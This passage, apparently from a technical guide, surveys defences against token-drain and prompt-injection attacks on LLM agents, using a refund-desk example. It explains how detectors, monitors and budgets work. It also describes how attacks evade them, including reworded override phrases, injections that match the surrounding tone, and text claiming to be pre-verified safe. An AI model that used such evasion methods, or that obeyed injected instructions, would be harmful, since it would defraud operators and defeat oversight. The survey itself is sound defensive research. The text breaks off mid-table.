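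Chen and colleagues' defence checks a window of recent activity for identical calls, repeated errors and steps without progress. The paper gives neither the thresholds nor the share of attacks these checks caught, so it is of little help in choosing a limit.

A loop is also weak evidence of an attack, because agents can get stuck without one. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that processes DNA sequencing data using an open model. The model often repeated a tool call after finishing its task, and a check for repeated calls went off 14 times in six sessions without an attacker. Each time, the program prompted the model to write its summary, which ended the loop in 12 cases.

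Some loops can be found in an agent's code before it runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for cycles with no effective limit. The tool reported 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. The rate of false reports was low, but it doesn't show how many such loops the scan missed. An operator who fixes these flaws first will have fewer accidental loops to investigate later.

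### Steps without verified progress

An attacker can avoid a repetition rule by varying the calls, but the task still doesn't advance. The operator's program can therefore count the steps since the last verified change of state. A change is verified when the program has checked it in a record the attacker doesn't control. For the refund agent, this could be a new entry at the payment service. A message from the model or the vendor's tool that the work is nearly done isn't verification.

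An ordinary refund reaches its payment at step 3, while the token drain reaches it at step 8. An alarm set for five steps without a change would go off at step 5. This is a little later than the alarm for repeated lookups, but it would still work if the tool made every call look different.

Counting steps alone is much cruder. In one test in *Persistent Billable State*, a limit of five consecutive tool steps interrupted all 60 harmless workflows, because each needed 8 to 12 steps. When the limit was enforced only if the context was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of them. A separate cost limit of $0.10 still stopped seven.

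They then tried tying the cost limit to progress. A run started with a $0.10 limit, which the program raised to $0.13 and then $0.16 as it verified milestones. On 24 harmless workflows, the agent completed 22 tasks under this policy and 13 under a fixed $0.10 limit. The fixed limit stopped nine runs early, and the flexible one stopped none. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

This comparison covered only one model, with the other limits switched off and no attack running. It is good evidence that progress checks interfere less with long tasks, but it doesn't measure how well they detect attacks. Progress checks are also hard to apply to open-ended work. A research agent may read for an hour without changing anything, and if each new page counts as progress, a hostile website could keep the agent running by supplying endless pages.

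### Reasoning length

Ideally, an operator would compare the length of the model's reasoning with the difficulty of the task, but difficulty is hard to measure. The kind of step can serve as a rough substitute, so the program divides the reasoning tokens at a step by the median for that kind of step in ordinary runs. If the refund agent usually writes 100 tokens of reasoning before an order lookup and now writes 5,000, the ratio is 50.

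The threshold should depend on the difficulty of what the agent has to do next, not on the difficulty of the text in its context. Looking up a customer's order is easy even if the email asking for it contains a hard logic puzzle. If the program used the email to estimate difficulty, an attacker could raise the threshold by choosing a harder puzzle.

There seems to be no published test of this detector, but results from Zhou and colleagues give some idea of how large the signal could be. When they added decoy problems to users' questions, the average output of Qwen-3-32B rose from 638 to 8,743 tokens, and that of Mistral Large from 127 to 1,453. An alarm set at ten times the ordinary length would catch outputs of either average length, but it would miss the effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose output grew by only half. These figures include all output, so they may understate the change in reasoning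 alone. An honest but complicated complaint can also cause long reasoning, and the operator would need to check how often that happens before using this signal to stop runs.

### Memory and latency on the server

Zhou and colleagues' tool attack also took up much of the server's memory and slowed other work. A busy hour can have the same effects, so the operator needs to measure memory use for each run, not just for the whole server. Measuring memory and disk use after each session ends also helps on the machine that runs the agent's tools.

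An operator who rents a model usually can't see the provider's memory use, but can divide each call's latency by the number of tokens written. If a call takes 42 seconds to write 4,000 tokens, the model is generating at its usual speed and the run itself is too long. If a 50-token call takes ten seconds, the server may be crowded, possibly because of someone else's run.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combined several such measurements for operators who run their own model. For each request, their system records the running time T, the peak GPU load G and the output length L. It compares them with the averages for harmless requests, T₀, G₀ and L₀:

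load score = √(T² + G² + L²) / √(T₀² + G₀² + L₀²)

A separate score measures how closely the request's pattern of time, memory, input length and output length resembles the harmless pattern. The quartile rule gives each score a normal range. If both scores fall outside their ranges, the system moves the request back in the queue. It also makes the model more likely to end long answers for users with a poor record. The system uses two scores because a harmless request with a long document can also take a lot of memory and time.

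The published load score adds seconds, percentages and tokens without rescaling them, so the largest numbers dominate. Suppose a harmless request takes 10 seconds at 90% GPU load and produces 300 tokens, while an attack takes 100 seconds at 98% and produces 4,096. The load score is 13.1, close to the 13.7 that output length alone would give. An operator who wants time and GPU load to matter should first divide each measurement by its average.

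Across six models and three attacks, about 99% of the alarms were correct, and the system caught at least 98% of the requests in each attack on average. Under attack, harmless users' throughput was up to nearly 500% higher than when requests were served in order of arrival. When there was no attack, the system slowed Llama-70B, which took 7,916 seconds instead of 4,750 to serve the harmless test requests, although most of the other models got slightly faster.

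The paper's "FPR", which reaches 6.6% in one test, is also easy to misread because it is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless requests that raised an alarm. The two can differ widely, depending on how many attacks are in the test.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on single model calls, not agents. It should work best against a request that produces one very long answer. An agent under attack may instead make many calls of normal length, as Gemini did in the *Clawdrain* test. To detect this attack, the operator would have to add up the measurements over the whole run.

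### Budgets that reserve tokens in advance

An alarm based on a running total goes off only after the agent has used the tokens. Chen and colleagues' system instead checks before each model call whether the run has enough tokens left for it. The system divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a token budget that the agent can't change.

The researchers set the budget using harmless runs of the same kind of task on the same model. For each run, they calculate how many tokens each subtask needed and keep the highest figure. They take a value high enough to cover 95% of the runs, adjust it by checking how well estimates from some runs predict the needs of others, and add a 2% margin. If the first request alone needs more than the estimate, they start from that larger figure instead. With the paper's settings, the adjustment requires at least 19 runs of each kind of task, so an operator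 can't set a budget this way for a task that the agent has done only a few times.

Before each call, the program reserves enough tokens for the full input and the longest answer the model may write. If the remaining budget is too small, the program doesn't make the call. After a call, it returns the unused tokens to the budget. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't create a new budget.

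Suppose the shop treats a refund as one subtask with a budget of 18,000 tokens and a maximum answer of 4,000. The token drain would then go as follows:

| Step | Used before the call | Input for this call | Reservation (input plus 4,000) | Total if the model uses it all | Input and output actually used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,550 | 5,550 | 5,550 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,900 | 5,900 | 7,500 | 1,950 |
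| 3 | 3,550 | 2,150 | 6,150 | 9,700 | 6,150 |
| 4 | 9,700 | 6,350 | 10,350 | 20,050 | Call not made |

At step 3, the filler takes up the whole 4,000-token answer, so the call uses its entire reservation. The run stops after 9,700 tokens, while the same threshold applied to the running total would have stopped it after 20,050. Without any limit, the attack would have used 123,350 tokens. The customer still doesn't get his refund, because the vendor's tool hasn't returned the order record.

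The shop also can't set the budget at the 8,600 tokens an ordinary refund uses. The refund needs a budget of 12,450 because the program reserves the full 4,000 tokens allowed for an answer before the last call. A high limit on answer length therefore requires a larger budget, even if the agent rarely writes long answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the complete defence against an agent with the same division into subtasks but no budgets. These are the results on Qwen, with each attack at full strength:

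| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |
| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Not given | 3 points lower |

The defence worked best against oversized tool results. Consumption stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens at every size tested. On DeepSeek, the defence cut consumption with the largest result from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. It made little difference to token use under false errors, which had added few tokens to begin with.

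The defence's drawback is clearest under the heaviest persistent-context attack, where the defended agent failed about one more task in seven than the undefended agent. An attacker who wants to keep the agent from finishing its work may therefore do better against the defended agent. The success rates also include runs that the system interrupted and then resumed, so an operator who adds a hard stop without a way to resume should expect more failures.

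The test doesn't show how much of the saving came from the budgets. The full defence also limits the size of tool results and replaces most of the history with a short handover when a subtask ends. Even without a token budget, either measure could reduce the damage from an oversized result.

The method suits the refund desk because the steps are predictable and the shop can check its own payment records. For open-ended research, it is harder to define the subtasks in advance or verify that the agent has completed them. The operator has to put these limits in the program around the model, since a hostile tool can ignore any limit in its own code. Even harmless tools rarely have such limits. *Persistent Billable State* examined 3,830 public code repositories for MCP tool servers and related software, and found visible signs of at least one of its four kinds of limit in only 71.

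## Detecting an override in what the agent reads

A limit on tokens or repeated calls would miss the refund agent's second payment, because the run that made it was short and used few tokens. The program around the agent can instead look for the cause by checking each text for hostile instructions before or while the model reads it.

### Where to put the check

The program receives every tool result before the model does, so it can check the text before adding it to the context. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) calls this check a tool-result boundary gate. The gate runs one or more detectors on the result, then blocks the text, passes it on with a warning, or marks it as quoted material. Four other research systems introduced such gates between April and July 2026, each under a different name.

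The gate should check the exact text the model will receive, including anything a script adds after a web page loads. Saved notes and messages from other agents need the same check.

The program also needs to check the user's message, because a user can attempt a direct injection. A clerk's request is supposed to contain instructions, so the program has to check whether the clerk has the authority to give them, whereas any attempt to direct the agent in a customer's email is suspicious because the customer has no such authority. Several of the detectors below work well on one of these kinds of input and badly on the other.

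Each check also delays the run. In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) timed seven detectors on user messages. Two small text classifiers took about 0.05 seconds per message, a known-answer check took 1.5 seconds, and the slowest method, which tests altered copies of the message, took 12.4 seconds. In an ordinary refund, which takes 9 seconds, the agent reads four texts (the request and three tool results). Checking all four would add 0.2, 6 or 50 seconds, respectively. Over a run of 100 steps, the fastest check would add about 5 seconds and the known-answer check almost two and a half minutes. Long web pages would take longer to check than the test messages did.

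The shop can save time by not checking texts that no stranger can write, such as the payment confirmation. It should still check the order record, which contains the customer's delivery note. The program can also run the check while the model works on its next step, and hold back any tool call until the check finishes. This avoids most of the delay, but the shop pays for a model call whose output it may have to discard.

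More checks also mean more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its errors are independent, about 4% of harmless refund runs will have at least one false alarm. For harmless runs with 100 texts, about 63% will. Munirathinam considers false alarms at the gate especially harmful because a wrongly blocked result can make the agent fail without any visible error.

### Pattern rules

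A pattern rule searches for wording seen in earlier attacks. One rule might look for a verb such as "disregard" shortly before the word "instructions", and another for a request to send a password to a web address. People write the rules by hand, so no training is needed, and the output is either a match or no match.

Munirathinam, an independent researcher, tested the rules in prompt-shield, an open-source tool that Munirathinam develops, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught 63% overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of attack:

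| Kind of attack | Average share caught |
|---|---|
| Tries to extract private data | About 99% |
| Openly tells the model to drop its instructions | About 92% |
| Looks like an ordinary request | About 37% |

The hidden passage in the kettle email, which imitates a new request from the clerk, belongs in the last row. The rules did even worse on another set of mostly reworded attacks, catching one of 60.

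The false-positive rate varied just as much. The rules flagged 0.9% of 339 harmless messages written to contain words common in attacks, but 32% of the 176 harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. Many of those tasks involve administrative actions that resemble what an attacker might ask for.

To catch reworded attacks, Munirathinam's tool uses a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It aligns the text with 187 known attack phrases, adds 3 points for each identical word and 2 for each listed synonym, and subtracts 1 for each mismatched or extra word. A four-word phrase scores 12 if an attacker copies it exactly and 8 if the attacker replaces every word with a listed synonym. If the tool divides by the highest possible score, the reworded phrase gets 0.67, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.6.

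This method caught 14 of the 60 attacks instead of 1. It also raised false alarms on the 339 harmless messages from 3 to 13. A question about instructions for a chemistry demonstration can trigger it, because asking to be shown instructions resembles an attempt to extract the system message.

Prompt-shield can also record how close each sender's earlier texts came to the limit. In one test, it let through ten texts that each scored 0.65, just under the limit of 0.7. It then lowered the limit for that sender and blocked an eleventh text that scored 0.63. This could catch someone who keeps emailing the shop to find wording that works, unless they change their address each time.

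### Trained text classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, instead of following written rules. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) describes two ways to build one. In the first, a small language model converts the document into a list of numbers, and a final layer uses them to calculate one score for "injected" and one for "clean". In the second, an ordinary LLM reads the document, and the program compares the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Both methods choose the answer with the higher score. Training adjusts the model to give the correct answer a higher score on the labelled examples.

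In the first design, the program can convert the two scores, z₁ for "injected" and z₀ for "clean", into a probability:

p(injected) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 88%. Choosing the higher score is the same as raising an alarm when the probability is above 50%, but an operator can set a different threshold.

Meta and the security company ProtectAI publish ready-made classifiers for detecting override attacks. Wang and colleagues tested them on messages to a cooking assistant that was supposed to refuse other topics. Neither classifier flagged any harmless cooking question, but the share of attacks they missed ranged from almost none to nearly all. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack that combined several standard tricks but missed more than 90% of attacks claiming that the assistant's job was already finished. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures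 to attack strategies that the classifiers weren't trained on.

Training or tuning can also lead a detector to recognise the style of the test attacks rather than injection itself. Munirathinam built a style detector on the theory that an injected passage has a different author from the rest of the document. It compares neighbouring stretches of 50 tokens on nine features, including sentence length and the share of capital letters, and raises an alarm if they differ sharply. Together with the pattern rules, it caught all 30 attacks in a test set whose injections were mostly in an aggressive, official style. It caught none in 30 new documents whose injections matched the tone of the surrounding text.

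It did flag two of the 20 harmless documents, both wiki pages. These pages typically have a bulleted list of specifications followed by a paragraph of explanation, which look as if two different people wrote them.

Combining the style detector with the pattern rules and the phrase comparison worked better, catching 22 of the 30 attacks while still raising two false alarms, a rate of 10%. It caught all 18 attempts to steal data, change the agent's role or misuse a tool, but only three of the six attempts to replace instructions directly. These samples are too small for precise rates, and the documents came from templates rather than real offices.

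### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check gives a separate model a simple task and tests whether the suspicious text distracts it. For the kettle email, it would work like this:

1. The program picks a random code, such as K7Q2.
2. It asks the test model to repeat the code and ignore whatever follows, and then adds the email.
3. If the answer contains the code, the email passes. If the code is missing, the test model probably followed something in the email, so the program raises an alarm.

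The basic version needs no training because any LLM can be the test model. The test model also needs no tools, so it can't issue a refund if it obeys the email.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method the most effective of the early detectors it compared, but the method missed attacks that didn't stop the test model from repeating the code. An added side task could go undetected for this reason, since the model might repeat the code and then also do what the email asks.

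In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to fix such misses by making the test model easier to distract. They alternate between two training stages. In the first, they optimise injected texts to mislead the agent's model while the test model still returns the code. In the second, they retrain the test model to omit the code when it reads those texts but still return it for clean ones. They leave the agent's own model unchanged, so it doesn't become easier to mislead.

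DataSentinel was tested on seven kinds of task, six models and nine existing attacks. It flagged almost no harmless texts and missed at most 7% of the inputs from any one attack. The ordinary known-answer check flagged up to 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of computer-optimised attacks.

Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they applied DataSentinel to users' messages. It flagged 37% to 40% of harmless questions to the cooking assistant, probably because a user's question is itself an instruction that can distract the test model. On two other assistants it raised no false alarms but missed 4% to 90% of attacks. These results are for users' messages, so they don't contradict the low error rates on documents, but they are a good reason not to use DataSentinel on the clerk's requests.

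It is less clear how well DataSentinel would work on customers' emails, since many of them also contain requests. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) concludes that known-answer checks have a structural weakness that fine-tuning and adversarial training can't easily fix. DataSentinel relies on both, so its results may not carry over to attackers who know how the check works.

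### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a model represents every token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Probes, such as the role probes of Ye and colleagues, are small classifiers trained on labelled texts to predict something about a new text from its activations.

Only someone who runs the model can normally read its activations. An operator who rents a model can first run the text through a separate open model and probe that model's activations, but the agent's model may react differently to the same text.

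#### PVDetector

PVDetector checks for signs that a request falls outside the agent's permitted purpose. Wang and colleagues built it from about 30 pairs of requests, with no examples of attacks. Both requests in a pair have the same system message. For a cooking assistant, one might be for a reason to recycle and the other for a cake recipe.

For each request, they record the activations at the last token, where the model has read everything and is about to answer. At each layer, they subtract the permitted request's activations from the forbidden request's, and average the differences over all N pairs:

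v = (1/N) × Σ (h_forbidden − h_permitted)

The result v is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new message, PVDetector measures how far its activations h lie along this direction:

score = (h · v) / |v|

With only two numbers per token, v might be (4, 3), which has length 5. A message with activations (5, 2) would score (20 + 6) / 5 = 5.2, and one with (1, 1) would score 1.4. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but the calculation is the same.

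PVDetector keeps the layers where forbidden and permitted requests differ at least as much as they do at the final layer. It combines the scores from those layers into one number and raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of 100 harmless messages would exceed it.

Disguising a forbidden request as an attack lowered its score, but usually not to the level of a harmless request. These are the results for the cooking assistant running on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The perplexity check is the one from the previous section, and Attention Tracker measures how far a text draws the model's attention away from its original instructions:

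| Detector | Seconds per check | False-positive rate | Attacks missed, by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 0.05 | 0% | 1% to 91% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% to 99% |
| Perplexity | 0.11 | 2.9% | 3% to 100% |
| DataSentinel | 1.45 | 40% | 3% to 39% |
| Attention Tracker | 1.59 | 2.4% | 0% to 5% |
| PVDetector | 0.11 | 0.9% | 0% |

PVDetector did almost as well on two other models. Its false-positive rate rose to 3.7% on an assistant for monitoring a production line, and it missed about a quarter of one attack type when the researchers reused a direction from a different assistant. An operator should therefore derive a new direction for each agent.

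The attacks all came from users and asked for something the assistant was supposed to refuse. The email that triggers a second refund is different because the agent is supposed to issue refunds. A direction that separates refund questions from requests for poems would probably miss it. The shop could try pairs that contrast refunds on the order under discussion with refunds on other orders, but nobody seems to have tested PVDetector on that kind of tool result.

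#### Instruction detection

In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a probe specifically for outside documents. They trained it on 100 ordinary Wikipedia articles and 100 articles with an inserted instruction. The open model Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) reads each document without being given a task.

The detector takes two measurements from layer 14 of the model's 32 layers. The first is the activations at the document's last token. The second is the gradient when the document is paired with the reply "Sure", which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. "Sure" is a natural reply to an instruction but not to an encyclopaedia article, so the gradients tend to differ. A small classifier uses both measurements to detect whether the document contains an instruction.

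The researchers tested it on new Wikipedia articles and on news articles with a different set of inserted instructions. TaskTracker, in the table, compares a model's activations before and after it reads the document:

| Method | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an LLM directly | 56.4% | 44.7% |
| TaskTracker | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| LLM fine-tuned as a classifier | 99.1% | 91.7% |
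| Instruction detection | 99.6% | 96.9% |

The gradients require an extra pass through the model but add little accuracy. With activations alone, accuracy was still 99.3% on Wikipedia and 96.2% on news, so an operator short of time could leave the gradients out.

When the program discarded every flagged document, the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 33.6% to 0.12%. The published version gives 0.03% as its main result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that discarding a whole document also loses the harmless information in it. An attacker could therefore keep agents from reading a page that other people need by adding an instruction to it.

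The bigger uncertainty for the shop is the harmless half of the data, which consists of encyclopaedia and news articles. These rarely ask their readers to do anything, whereas almost every email to a support desk does. The detector may therefore have learned to flag any text that makes a request, including the email from the honest customer with the cracked kettle. The shop would have to test the detector on its own emails to find out.

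### Which internal signals track an injection

A detector can flag an injection that the model ignores and miss one that the model obeys. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) examined how five internal signals respond to ignored and obeyed injections. Gupta and Tembey, from the security company Operant AI, used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts on each of two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They sorted the attacks by whether the model's answer did what the attacker wanted.

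The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Signal | What it measures | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the whole prompt resembles injected ones | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
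| J-lens | Whether attack-related concepts appear in the activations | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | Whether attention moves away from the real task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | Whether outside text resembles a system message to the model | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

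PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that these two signals reflect recognition of the attack. An obvious attack is easy for the detector to spot, but also for the model to recognise and reject. The other three signals seem closer to reflecting how much the outside text influences the answer.

This makes a detector's overall score hard to interpret. PIShield scored 0.79 over all attacks on Qwen, 60% of which had failed. It scored 0.90 on the failed attacks and 0.64 on the ones that worked. A test made up mostly of failed attacks can therefore make a detector look good even if it misses many of the attacks that work.

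The explanation for the split is less certain than the split itself. Researchers trained the exposure probe to recognise that an injection was present, yet it did better on attacks that worked. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey also added text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. This step produced 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so some signals may have responded to the added text. This matters less on Qwen, where the added text produced only 53 of the 800 successes and the same split appeared.

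The study also adapted some of the methods, used one prompt format and tested only two models of similar size. Attention Tracker scored highest for successful attacks on both models, but in the tests by Wang and colleagues, it missed 79% of one attack type on the production-line assistant.

A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues of 634 steps in which an agent had read an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Gupta and Tembey also describe BASIS, a system with one probe for detecting injected text and another for predicting which attacks will work. The first probe separated injected from clean text perfectly but scored only 0.71 at predicting which attacks would work, while the second scored 0.95. To train the second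 kind of probe, an operator would need examples of the model obeying attacks, not just reading them.

### What checking the text can't settle

A document can contain an instruction that the agent should follow. A coding agent may need the setup steps in a project's documentation, and the refund agent may look up a policy page with an instruction to accept late returns in January. If a customer puts the same sentence in an email, it becomes an attempt to change the rules. A detector that sees only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases, so the program must also take into account who wrote it. According to Gupta and Tembey, results from the AgentDyn benchmark showed that defences which look effective on fixed tests can block helpful instructions when an agent works in a changing environment.

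An override also doesn't have to look like an instruction. A delivery note might falsely state that a manager has already approved a refund, or a clerk might shift the agent's role over several harmless-looking messages. In WAInjectBench, another benchmark that Gupta and Tembey cite, detectors did substantially worse on web-agent attacks that contain no explicit instruction or visible change to the page. A run may therefore contain an override even if no check raises an alarm.

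An alarm doesn't show that the agent followed the hidden instructions. If the gate flags the kettle email but lets it through with a warning, the agent may ignore the hidden passage and refund only the kettle. To find out, the operator has to check what the agent did next, and ideally trace each action back to the text that caused it.

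## Detecting an override in what the agent reasons and does

If the hidden passage in the kettle email gets past every text check, the agent's behaviour may still show that something is wrong. A detector can check whether an action serves the user's request, repeat the step without the request, trace the action to the text that caused it, or read the agent's reasoning. Researchers have tested all four approaches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases.

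### Does the action serve the request?

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a language model to compare everything the agent does with what the user asked for:

1. The model lists the tasks in the user's request.
2. It then lists the instructions in each later message, including tool results, and the tool calls that the agent proposes.
3. It scores each item from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks, and adds up the scores.
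4. If the total for a tool call is 0, the program blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If the total for an instruction in a tool result is 0, the agent gets the result with a warning.

An intermediate step can still score well, such as checking which rooms are free when the user wants to book a meeting room. If the user wants to write to Alice, an email to Bob doesn't contribute to that task.

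The strongest of three attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time without the check and 2.1% with it. The check requires extra model work on every message, first to extract the instructions and then to score them. The check also relies on a language model's judgement, and Jia, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to it.

They measured how many tasks the agent completed, but not how often the check raised a false alarm. *AgentTracer* (2026) gives a false-alarm rate for a similar check, tested on 100 runs without any injection. The check flagged 38 of 394 steps. Manual review found that the agent had strayed from the request in 25 of those. The other 13 were false alarms, or 3.5% of the legitimate steps. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one in ten ordinary refund runs, with three tool calls each, would have at least one false alarm.

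The check also depends on how precisely the user states the task. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, the list defines the tasks, so following it is legitimate. The clerk's request to deal with the next email is just as open, and a model might reasonably decide that it covers a second refund mentioned in the email.

### Running the step again without the request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, tested whether the agent would take the same action if it had never seen the user's request. If it would, the action probably came from something in the tool results. At each step, the program does the following:

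1. It gives the model the tool results so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
2. It saves any tool calls that the model makes in this masked run, without carrying them out.
3. It compares the real agent's next tool call with all the saved ones.
4. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the run before the real call takes effect.

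The program saves the calls because the masked run, with no user task to do first, may reach the injected task several steps before the real agent does. It ignores the text around the calls, which can differ even when both runs obey the same instruction. When the researchers compared that text too, their strongest attack's success rate rose from 1% to 17%.

Without any defence, that attack had succeeded against GPT-4o 51% of the time. The masked run roughly doubles the number of model calls, so an ordinary refund would cost about six cents instead of three. It adds proportionally less delay because it can happen at the same time as the real step.

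The method flagged 9 of the 97 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.3%. In one of them, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contained a request to transfer the money to a certain account. The masked run followed that request, so its payment matched the real one. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine alarms point to real risks, because the users had told the agent to follow outside instructions without checking them. That may be true of a to-do list on a web page, but paying a bill and refunding a customer who asks for a refund are ordinary jobs. The method could therefore stop almost every harmless run at the support desk.

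The researchers also examined 66 attacks that got through:

| Why the method missed the attack | Share |
|---|---|
| The attack worked through the agent's answer, with no tool call to compare | 73% |
| The real agent reused information it already had, while the masked run fetched it again | 15% |
| The agent made up information instead of calling a tool | 6% |
| The agent called a tool that didn't exist | 6% |

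The first row would include the data theft from the earlier logs, which worked through an image link in the answer.

The paper's title calls the defence provable, but the proof applies to a version that averages the results of many different masks. Suppose the average similarity score for harmless actions is 0.3 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. With n masks, the chance of a false alarm is at most:

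e^(−2n(0.5 − 0.3)²)

With 100 masks, that is about 0.03%. The formula assumes that the masks make independent errors, which is doubtful because the same model reads the same tool results each time. A legitimate refund request could cause errors with most of the masks at once. Using 100 masks would also add 100 model calls per step.

*AttriGuard* (2026) instead treats a match as a sign that a call is safe. It compares each call with the actions of a second, "shadow" agent and allows any call that resembles one of them. It rejects a call that uses the right tool on the wrong target, such as a visit to a different website from the one the user named. But if the injected text also misleads the shadow agent, the harmful call passes.

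### Tracing an action to the text behind it

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that looks for the passages that led to an action and judges only those.

In the first, an open model reads the user's task, the tool results and the proposed action. The program measures the model's attention to each token of the tool results as the model processes the action. It keeps the three 10-token stretches with the most attention, along with the 150 tokens before and 50 after each one. By step 5 of the overridden refund run, the tool results contain 1,300 tokens, of which this would keep 630.

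In the second, a monitor model reads those passages with the task, the action and a list of written rules. It outputs a short explanation and a verdict, and copies any injected instruction it finds. For example, there are separate rules for instructions that go beyond the user's task and for text made to look like a system message. The operator can change the rules, and anyone investigating an alarm can see which ones the monitor relied on.

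Tracing may matter less than the rules. On AgentDojo, a monitor that read all the tool results did about as well as one that read only the passages selected by tracing. Tracing helped more on long documents. On a set of code-completion tasks, one attack succeeded 10% of the time without tracing and 3% with it.

All three systems have published results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, against similar attacks that present the injected instruction as important:

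| System | Model work added | Attack success, before and after | Attacks stopped that would otherwise have worked | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Extraction and scoring for each message | 47.7%, 2.1% | About 96% | 69%, 73% |
| MELON | One extra call per step | 51.0%, 1.0% | About 98% | 80%, 68% |
| AgentWatcher | One tracing pass and one monitor call per checked action | 31%, 1% | About 97% | 73%, 70% |

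The figures in the fourth column are estimates based on the drop in attack success. They differ too little to rank the systems, since the teams started from different attack success rates and AgentWatcher's test used a sample of 200 cases. GPT-4o is also an old model, and most of the attacks were fixed templates not designed to evade these checks. The last column shows a clearer difference, with MELON stopping many more harmless tasks than the others.

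Wang, Zou and colleagues tested attacks on their own monitor, including text that claimed the content was already verified as safe. On the code-completion tasks, between 3% and 9% of these attacks succeeded.

Each check takes 8.2 seconds on one AI chip, almost as long as an ordinary refund takes from start to finish. The researchers therefore recommend checking only risky actions, so the shop could check refunds but not lookups.

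Rule 13 is a bigger problem for the shop. Under this rule, the monitor treats content as harmless if it comes from the source named in the user's task, so that an agent can follow instructions in an email the user asked it to read. But the clerk asked the agent to read the kettle email, so the monitor could treat the hidden passage in it as harmless too. Under the rule against extra tasks, the monitor would flag the passage, so it would have to decide which rule applies. The shop could replace rule 13 with a narrower one, under which an email may request a refund only on the sender's own orders.

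Even with good rules, the monitor can mistake a normal message for an attack. In one test, the user wanted to buy a pencil set. The agent also read an email from a friend who asked for a light bulb and included her password so that the agent could pay from her account. The benchmark counts that email as harmless, but the monitor raised an alarm while the agent was confirming a security code for the pencils, not buying the light bulb. The monitor's instructions tell it to report any injection in the passages, even one that the agent has ignored, so its alarms, like those of a text check, don't show whether the agent followed the injection.

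### When the agent decides

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens between reading an injection and acting. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the model's obedience is already determined when it reads the injection or is determined during its reasoning.

They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the first step at which the injection was in the context. From each starting point, they let the agent finish the run several times, usually eight without reasoning and four with it. If the agent always obeys the injection from some starting points and never from others, the text it has read determines the outcome. If it only sometimes obeys from the same starting point, the outcome also depends on something that happens after it reads the text.

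Let p be the share of reruns from one starting point in which the agent obeys, and m the overall share. The part of the outcome already fixed at the moment of reading is:

V = variance of p across starting points / (m × (1 − m))

Suppose the agent obeys 90% of the time from half of the starting points and 10% of the time from the rest. Then m is 0.5, the variance of p is 0.16, and V is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. V is 1 if the starting point fully determines whether the agent obeys, and 0 if the agent obeys equally often from every starting point.

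The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with or without reasoning. Across all four kinds of task, V fell from 0.91 to 0.62 when reasoning was on. It fell on each kind of task separately, most of all on travel, from 0.90 to 0.35. The pattern was less consistent across the other models:

| Agent model | Tasks | V without reasoning | V with reasoning | Obeyed without reasoning | Obeyed with reasoning |
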